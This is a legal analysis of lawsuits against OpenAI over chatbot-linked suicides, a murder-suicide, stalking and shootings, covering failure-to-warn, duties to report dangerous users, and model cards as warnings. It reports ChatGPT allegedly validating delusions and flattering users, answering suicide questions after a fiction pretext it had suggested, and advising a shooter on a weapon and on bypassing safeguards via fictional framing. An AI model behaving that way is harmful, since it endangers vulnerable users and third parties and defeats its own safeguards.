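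A user's violation of the terms does not decide the case if the court asks, as in *Moran*, whether the maker could have foreseen that general kind of use. The Raines' complaint describes California's test for defective design similarly, as covering any use that is intended or reasonably foreseeable.

By that standard, OpenAI would have great difficulty arguing that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, because it had built software to detect them. According to the complaint, its written rules for the model also told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, which suggests that OpenAI expected such requests. If its terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, that would be further evidence that it expected some people to try.

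OpenAI's better argument is that it foresaw the danger and took precautions, which Raine got around. In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT at first resisted his question about suicide methods and offered crisis resources, then answered after he said he was "building a character". But his parents allege that ChatGPT had previously offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. If so, he needed no technical skill to get past the safeguard, only an excuse that ChatGPT had supplied, and a developer can foresee that people will use such an excuse.

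His conduct could still affect the size of any award. California juries can reduce damages for shared fault, and OpenAI could ask for a reduction because of how Raine used ChatGPT. The jury would have to decide how much blame, if any, to put on a 16-year-old in a crisis.

The 100 referrals to help are stronger evidence than the terms, because Adam Raine would have seen them during his conversations. They support OpenAI's claim that he would have ignored a further warning. But a referral to a crisis line is different from a warning that ChatGPT may deepen a user's dependence on it, or that its safeguards can fail in long conversations. The referrals also went only to Adam, so they do not show how his parents would have responded if OpenAI had warned them.

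After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use of ChatGPT and receive an alert if the teenager may be in distress. This suggests that it was practical to reach parents, at least those who set up the controls, but it doesn't show that the Raines would have set them up.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, also prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot escape liability by saying that its model wrote a dangerous dosing schedule on its own.

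The argument might otherwise have had some appeal, because developers do not program a model's individual answers. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that this may make AI harder to fit into the usual analysis of defective designs, in which a plaintiff proposes a safer alternative.

The statute still allows other defenses, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI can therefore argue that Raine's use was unforeseeable, or that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Courts may find the distinction hard to enforce, because a lawyer could use much the same evidence to argue that the model acted by itself, which the statute forbids, or that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the model would do, which it permits. The permitted argument at least requires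 the developer to explain what it tested and what it learned.

### One conversation, two kinds of harm

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions and helped direct them at Adams, as Fortune (2025) reported. Less than three weeks later, Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide.

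OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first. He refused on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that federal courts may defer to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and that Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one.

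One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about harm to others and self-harm. Seeborg wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's, as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling decided only which courts could hear the cases, not whether OpenAI knew of either risk or should have given a warning.

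The reasoning still matters because it implies that a plaintiff must prove more than that a developer knew its chatbot was dangerous in some way. If a developer's tests had shown its model encouraging suicidal users, but nobody had tested how it responded to people who suspected their relatives of plotting against them, the developer would have actual knowledge of the first risk but not the second. Abungu's broad categories of foreseeable harm would make this distinction much less important.

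Adams's estate can reply without relying on so broad a category. Both deaths allegedly resulted from the same fault in ChatGPT, which confirmed a user's delusions. A developer that knew of this fault could have anticipated that some users would hurt themselves and others would attack the people they feared. The risk is still specific enough to describe in a warning, such as "This chatbot may agree with false beliefs."

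But a warning on Soelberg's screen could not have reached his mother, and Soelberg, who believed that ChatGPT had uncovered a conspiracy, might have dismissed it. Adams's estate therefore seems to have a stronger claim about the chatbot's design than about the missing warning, unless OpenAI had a duty to alert someone outside the conversation. OpenAI is contesting such a duty in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned.

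### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The suit by Adams's estate is now one of several against OpenAI. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. McGuireWoods reports that in one of the suits, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate him.

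The plaintiffs in those seven cases asked the state's courts to handle them together, along with the Raines' suit. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California granted the request on February 3, combining twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. The order recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. It did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI failed to warn anyone. According to National Law Review, OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", so the company evidently intends to dispute that it is a product.

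Coordinating the cases should make it easier to establish what OpenAI knew, since most of the evidence about GPT-4o's testing and release will be the same in each. But some plaintiffs allege suicide and others delusions, and they may need different evidence for each kind of harm. If Seeborg's reasoning is right, a document about one risk may not prove knowledge of the other.

On October 14, 2026, lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco, which they expect to join the group. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

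### False reassurance and the states' lawsuits

On the same October day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits of their own. They coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages in their complaints, but each filed in their own state. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight new complaints.

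The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They focus on the company's reassurances to parents and cite its claim that its app was suitable for users aged 12 or 13 and over. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, and reinforcing delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

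The families say that OpenAI failed to disclose a danger, while the states say that it gave people a false impression of safety. The states could therefore use OpenAI's marketing as evidence even if the company also published some warnings. They also cite whistleblowers and internal critics as evidence that the company should have known better, which is similar to the families' argument about GPT-4o.

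The two theories can also support each other. A parent who sees an app rated for ages 12 and over has less reason to look for a warning about psychological dependency, and a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would do little to correct the impression the rating gives. OpenAI might answer that an age rating does not guarantee that every conversation will be safe. Courts in nine states may now have to decide how an ordinary parent would understand the rating, and they could reach different conclusions.

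## Must a developer report a dangerous user?

A warning on the screen does little to protect people the user means to hurt. The developer would have to stop the user or alert the police or the intended victims, and American law does not usually require anyone to do that for a stranger. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada argue that OpenAI had such a duty because its staff had reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier.

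### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of what happened next in a letter to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon. She wrote that staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

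The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The government of British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected the advice. O'Leary's letter mentions no such recommendation.

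The dispute is mainly about how OpenAI judged what it knew. A company generally counts as knowing what its employees learn at work, so OpenAI can't easily deny actual knowledge of the messages its staff reviewed. But staff could see alarming messages without knowing that the user would attack someone. If two of OpenAI's reviewers did see a credible threat, the company would find it much harder to argue that the danger was apparent only in hindsight.

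After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police about it.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). In apologizing, Altman conceded that OpenAI could have alerted the police, but not that the law required it to.

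### The lawsuits in California

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families sued OpenAI and Altman in California, where the company is based. In early September, 30 more plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

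OpenAI first argued that the cases were in the wrong country. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions that the company filed that month. OpenAI said that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's policing, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools, and that the witnesses and records were in the province.

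The province itself disagreed. On September 21 its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that it had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco because the decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made in the United States. "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Other plaintiffs added in November that nearly everyone involved in the review worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

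On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on broader grounds. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

They had also tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the conversations released on December 8, except for narrow redactions and the passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

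Some of the conversations may already be known. In two articles that fall, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer "super cute", advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. At least one of the articles relied on unnamed sources, so the released records will be better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote and when.

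### The special-relationship rule

Under American tort law, a person who sees a stranger walking toward a cliff generally has no duty to warn them. One exception covers people who have a "special relationship" with the person in danger or with the dangerous person. A jailer, for instance, may have to protect others from a prisoner.

The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told a psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. The police held him briefly, decided that he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

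Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Depending on the facts, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Most states now recognize some version of this duty (Fortune, 2026).

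Under the original rule, a therapist could be liable for missing a danger that a competent colleague would have noticed, so the rule covered constructive as well as actual knowledge. California's legislature later narrowed it. Under the state's Civil Code, a therapist is liable for failing to protect others from a patient only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a court that treated OpenAI exactly like a therapist would therefore still have to decide whether Van Rootselaar had threatened anyone in particular.

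In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court set out how courts should decide whether somebody had a duty to protect a person from a third party. Teenage athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, and the United States Olympic Committee. The court prescribed two steps:

1. The plaintiff must show a special relationship, or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect.
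2. If there is one, the court considers whether policy reasons justify limiting the duty. These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, how much blame the defendant deserves, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

The athletes' claim against USA Taekwondo could proceed because the lower court had found a special relationship between the organization and the coach, who had to register with it. Their claim against the Olympic Committee failed because the lower court had found no such relationship there.

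Under *Brown*, a plaintiff can't skip the first step by proving that the harm was foreseeable. The Tumbler Ridge families could therefore persuade a judge that OpenAI foresaw the danger and still lose.

### Was ChatGPT enough like a therapist?

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relied on *Tarasoff* in an October 29 filing. He argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, and that OpenAI therefore had a responsibility to act on its reviewers' warnings. OpenAI and Altman replied that neither they nor ChatGPT are "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law.

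This reply defeats a claim under the therapists' rule, but it does not settle whether some other special relationship existed, since USA Taekwondo had no therapist's license either. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the *Tarasoff* duty could extend to AI companies because the duty rests on special knowledge of a danger and on responsibility for the dangerous person. It adds that courts should limit any such duty according to the nature of the relationship and the source of the information.

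Developers are fairly comparable to therapists in what they can know about a dangerous person. People tell ChatGPT things they might otherwise tell only a therapist, and OpenAI has software and trained staff to find threats in what they write. But a therapist meets the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and is professionally trained to distinguish a violent fantasy from a plan. OpenAI's reviewers read transcripts of conversations they took no part in. ChatGPT can ask the user questions, but it does not decide whether to call anyone.

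The comparison is weaker on control. A therapist can sometimes have a patient committed to a hospital. OpenAI can close a user's account, but that gives it almost no control over what the user does with a gun. USA Taekwondo is a closer match in one respect, because it could also exclude someone. But the coach's position in the sport gave him access to his victims, while Van Rootselaar did not need ChatGPT to reach her family or her school.

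The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that OpenAI was more than a bystander. The rule that there is no duty to rescue protects people who did not create the danger, so a person who digs a pit and sees someone about to fall in can't rely on it. If the records show that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar improve a weapon or encouraged her plans, the families could argue that OpenAI's product increased the risk, without having to show that it resembled a therapist. This argument depends on whether ChatGPT's help made a real difference to the attack, and perhaps on whether she received it before or after the ban.

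OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it does books and video games, whose makers have usually defeated suits claiming that their work inspired a killing. If the judge agrees, this defense could defeat a claim that ChatGPT's words encouraged the shooter, though advice on a real weapon is harder to compare to a novel. The defense is much less relevant to the claim that OpenAI's managers failed to call the police, because a duty to call would not restrict what ChatGPT may write.

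Even if OpenAI had a duty to report, the plaintiffs must prove that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. British Columbia says that a call "could have" done so, which would not be enough at trial. The police would have received the report about eight months before the attack, and what they could have done with it depends on what Van Rootselaar had written by then. In *Tarasoff*, the police acted on a psychologist's direct request and still released Poddar. A report to the police does not guarantee safety, though eight months would have given the authorities time to do more than conduct one interview.

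### A shooter whose plans OpenAI says it could not have known

OpenAI has a stronger argument about knowledge in the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued in federal court for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Law360 reports that Joshi alleges ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans and says it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

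An NBC editor wrote that ChatGPT had "advised" the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, that a mass shooting would get more coverage if it involved several children. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, objects to the word "advised", arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously show an intention to kill.

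A developer can look at an account's whole history, as OpenAI's reviewers do when they investigate a flag, so the relevant evidence is what the conversations showed together. A journalism student might ask a single question about what determines the coverage of a shooting, but that innocent explanation is less persuasive if the same account also asked about guns, crowds and times of day. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in April 2026 that his office would subpoena OpenAI about Ikner's use of its chatbot.

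The lawsuits over the two shootings therefore involve different kinds of knowledge. Joshi will probably have to argue for constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable company would have recognized the danger in Ikner's questions. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a review that OpenAI admits took place. A court could accept a duty to report in the Canadian cases and reject it in Florida without deciding how closely a developer must monitor its users.

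### A victim who told OpenAI

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the alleged victim contacted the company herself. The suit, filed in San Francisco on April 9, 2026, alleges that a 53-year-old man stalked his former girlfriend. The details that follow are allegations from the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC.

The man came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After the relationship ended, he had ChatGPT write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about Doe and sent some to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave him an "integrity score" of 96 percent and Doe 26 percent.

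On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed his account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day, saying it had done so after "carefully reviewing" the account. The next day it apologized and restored his access. Over the following days, he sent OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports on Doe. The team replied as though he only had a problem logging in, and he then begged them to call, saying it was "a matter of life or death".

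On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI. She gave the man's name and email address, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her message "extremely serious and troubling" and saying it was reviewing the information. She heard nothing more. Over the next two months, the man left her threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead, and texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and later ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

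Doe has not seen the man's full chat records, so some of her claims depend on inference. For example, her lawyers say that the employee who restored his access was looking at an account that contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe knows of that title from a screenshot he sent in late September, almost a month after the account was restored, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee looked.

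The weapons flag may also have been wrong. Many of the man's documents were about suffocation, including one about "400 million in-utero asphyxiations per night", and a classifier could mistake such material for a plan to kill large numbers of people. An employee could have correctly rejected that flag and still missed that the man was harassing someone. Judge Seeborg's ruling in the Soelberg case likewise distinguished knowing about one danger from knowing about another.

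Doe's message largely removes this difficulty. It named the user and the victim, and described the harm and ChatGPT's part in it. A drug maker has to take a doctor's complaint seriously even if it cannot be sure the drug was responsible, and a company that promises to review a report of stalking has no better excuse to ignore it. OpenAI would still have had to check the report, because a vengeful person could make one up to get an innocent person banned. But its safety team already had the man's link to one of the reports about Doe.

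A warning would have added less here than in most cases, because Doe already knew her former boyfriend was dangerous. But she did not know what his conversations contained, and she could not end them. Her first claim is for negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person likely to use it dangerously, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. This claim does not require a special relationship, because the defendant creates the risk by supplying the thing. It fits the Tumbler Ridge review poorly, because OpenAI took ChatGPT away from Van Rootselaar after that review, at least until Van Rootselaar opened another account.

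Doe also asked for a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to cut off the man's access to ChatGPT, stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to return, according to *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, after she sued, OpenAI said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments" with clinicians' help.

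### Two federal statutes

Congress already requires online companies to report one kind of misuse. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined. But the statute does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material.

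The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers of electronic communication services from disclosing what their customers write. One exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give the relevant communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A provider that discloses nothing does not violate this section.

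| | § 2258A | § 2702(b)(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Apparent child sexual abuse material | Danger of death or serious physical injury |
| What triggers it | Actual knowledge | Good-faith belief that an emergency requires disclosure without delay |
| Must the provider report? | Yes | No, but it may |
| Who receives the information | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | A governmental entity |
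| Must the provider search? | No | No |

OpenAI could argue that Congress knew how to require reports but, in the emergency exception, chose only to permit them. The plaintiffs can answer that privacy law did not stop OpenAI from reporting, since the statute permits disclosure, and that state tort law can still require what federal law allows.

Another reason for the difference is that a duty to report known threats would be much harder to apply than the existing duty to report known images. A reviewer can often tell that an image is illegal by looking at it, but with a violent message the reviewer has to predict what its author will do, and many people who write about violence never hurt anyone.

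The emergency exception is also narrow. If the Stored Communications Act applies, a company could break the law by sending police a user's messages when its reviewer thinks the user will probably attack someone eventually but sees no sign that the attack will be soon. The exception does not let the company send the messages to a potential victim, though a warning that reveals nothing the user wrote might be lawful.

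But the Act may not cover chatbots. It was written in the 1980s for services that carry messages between people, and a ChatGPT user is writing to a machine. When OpenAI relied on the Act to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI didn't need an exception under it to call the police.

CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots would still leave AI companies without rules for what they must do when their systems detect alarming behavior.

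### How OpenAI changed its threshold

With no clear legal rule, OpenAI's own policy determines which users it reports to the police. In June 2025 the threshold was credible and imminent planning. O'Leary writes that the company has made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who don't discuss a target, a means and a time but may still be about to commit violence, which implies that reviewers had looked for these details. Experts in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today.

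O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that it made at least some of the changes before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when and got no answer.

The date of OpenAI's change could matter a great deal. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a precaution that a company took after an injury to prove that it was negligent. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to improve. It would not protect a change that OpenAI made before the injury, in, say, the autumn of 2025. A plaintiff could then ask why OpenAI hadn't applied its better test to the accounts it had recently banned for violence. This would have meant reviewing old cases, but only a small and unusually worrying group.

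After the shooting, Minister Solomon similarly asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it, as Osman reported in March 2026 (*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). This would take far more work than re-examining the banned accounts.

O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds OpenAI's software uses. The threshold checks may affect more people than the referral policy, because reviewers can consider a referral only after an account comes to their attention.

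### The case against reporting more people

Some critics of OpenAI worry that it will report users too often. In September 2025, five months before the shooting, Techdirt (2025), a technology blog, argued that reasonable demands to hold the company liable for Adam Raine's death had led it to announce that it would scan conversations and report some users to the police. On this view, suing chatbot makers over a death may lead to more surveillance.

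In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, said that OpenAI was not necessarily obliged to volunteer information to the Canadian government. She also questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Police usually need legal authority to read someone's private messages. If a company reads them first and must report whatever looks suspicious, the police may learn things they could not have searched for themselves.

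Justice Clark made a version of this argument in his *Tarasoff* dissent. He warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, that fewer dangerous people would get treatment, and that therapists afraid of lawsuits would have harmless patients committed. A chatbot is a worse source of treatment than a therapist, so society loses less if people stop confiding in it. But a developer has many more users than a therapist has patients, so its mistakes could send the police to many innocent people. In the invented example in the section on monitoring, most of the accounts still flagged after human review belonged to people who were planning nothing.

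A duty to report would make this worse if it penalized companies only for failing to report. If a company can be sued for every attack it fails to report but owes nothing when its report sends armed officers to a crime novelist, its lawyers will advise it to report the novelist. The police would have more reports to sort through and might give less attention to each one, including the few urgent ones.

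This is a good argument for a narrow duty, but not for having none. A court could require a report only when a trained reviewer has read the conversations and concluded that the user poses a credible threat of serious violence to others. That rule would cover the Tumbler Ridge case if the plaintiffs prove their claims about the two employees, and it would not oblige OpenAI to call the police about every disturbing question. The rule would probably not help Joshi unless somebody at OpenAI had reviewed Ikner's account before the shooting.

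The objection is even weaker when a named victim asks for help, as Doe did. OpenAI could have reviewed the account she complained about, answered her and suspended the man while it investigated, without scanning anyone else's conversations or calling the police.

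## Does a model card count as a warning?

A developer sued over a model's dangerous answer could argue that the model's system card disclosed the risk. The injured patient would probably reply that they had never heard of the card. In a failure-to-warn case, the jury usually has to decide whether a warning was adequate, so producing one doesn't end the case.

### What makes a warning adequate

An adequate warning names the specific risk and makes clear how serious it is, as in "Stopping this drug quickly can bring back seizures, which can kill." The statement "AI can make mistakes" does neither. The warning must also reach someone who can act on it, in a form that person is likely to notice and understand. An article by Fabergé in a chemistry journal on the flammability of cologne would not have helped the teenagers with the candle.

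Marketing can undermine an otherwise adequate warning. *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973) concerned Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that could cause a fatal blood disease. The company had printed warnings, but it had also promoted the drug vigorously to doctors. The California Supreme Court held that such promotion could cancel out a warning by persuading doctors to disregard it. A developer could weaken its warnings in the same way by advertising its chatbot's medical knowledge, or by choosing an age rating that reassures parents. The chatbot's calm, confident answers may have a similar effect, since they give users little reason to look for a warning.

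### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document that developers would publish with each model they release. It would list the model's intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, the data behind the model, its error rates for different groups of people, and any caveats. One of their examples was a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, with separate results by age and gender.

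A model card of a page or two may be enough for a smile detector, but no document could list everything out of scope for ChatGPT. Cards for general-purpose models have grown into long technical reports, such as Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The result closest to a product warning in that card is the score on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which was 94 percent in Anthropic's app but only 60 percent through the API.

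Here is how that card might fare as a warning to three different readers.

| | Patient asking about a medicine | App maker using the API | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the specific risk? | Barely: it covers advice on illegal drugs, but gives no separate result for unsafe changes to a prescription | Partly: it shows that safeguards are weaker through the API, but cannot cover the finished app | Yes for weapons and cyberattacks, less so for everyday harm |
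| Does it convey the severity? | No: a percentage gives a patient no idea of what could happen to them | Partly | Mostly |
| Does it reach someone who can act? | No: the patient sees a chat window | Yes, if somebody at the company reads it | Yes |
| Does it survive the marketing? | Doubtful | Probably, if the company has technical staff | Yes |

The model card is least useful as a warning to the person most likely to get hurt. It is much more useful to the app maker, which can see from the lower API score that it needs its own safeguards.

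Publishing the card could even weaken the developer's position in court, because the 60 percent score proves that Anthropic knew about the weakness. If a jury decided that the card had not reached the right people, the company would have supplied evidence of its actual knowledge without gaining a defense.

### What developers disclose about use and harm

Anthropic discloses more than most developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2025 index kept only nine of the previous year's questions unchanged and made several others stricter, so some of the fall may come from a harder test. But companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The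 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier.

The averages for individual subjects matter more here than the totals.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policies | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Risks of the model | 32% |
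| Impact, including which products use the model and who their users are | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |

Companies are fairly open about which uses they prohibit, but much less open about how customers actually use their models. Rules and terms of use protect the company. All 13 developers publish their terms, which Wan and colleagues point out can help a developer defend itself in court. A useful warning depends more on the subjects at the bottom of the table. Only four of the 13 had tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release, and only three had published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

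No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed that they lack key information about how deployers use their models. That disclosure is useful to a hospital, which then knows that nobody else is watching for a pattern of bad answers.

The index measures whether a company publishes information, not whether the information is right or whether anyone reads it. It covers models that were current in May 2025, and it misses some important disclosures. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had published much more than Anthropic about its product's effects on mental health, but none of the 100 questions covered this. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning would matter more to a worried parent than most of what the index counts.

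Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a later review of 13 organizations, found that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI. Companies also report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what companies should publish, for whom, and to inform which decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so the two publications are not independent. Still, their question is a good one to ask about a system card. A document that helps a regulator judge the risk of biological weapons need not also be readable by a patient, if the patient is warned elsewhere.

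### Disclaimers in the chatbot's answers

For a patient, the obvious place for a warning is the answer itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models' answers include a medical disclaimer. The researchers collected 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, with 100 in each of five areas, such as emergencies and medication safety, and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Between February and April 2025, they put each question three times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and each image three times to models from the same companies except DeepSeek. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated outright that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice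 to see a doctor did not count.

| Year of the model's release | Answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, still gave a disclaimer for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10 percent, which would make the fall smaller.

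The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of its answers about medication. Even before the decline, a patient who asked it about lamotrigine would almost certainly not have seen a disclaimer.

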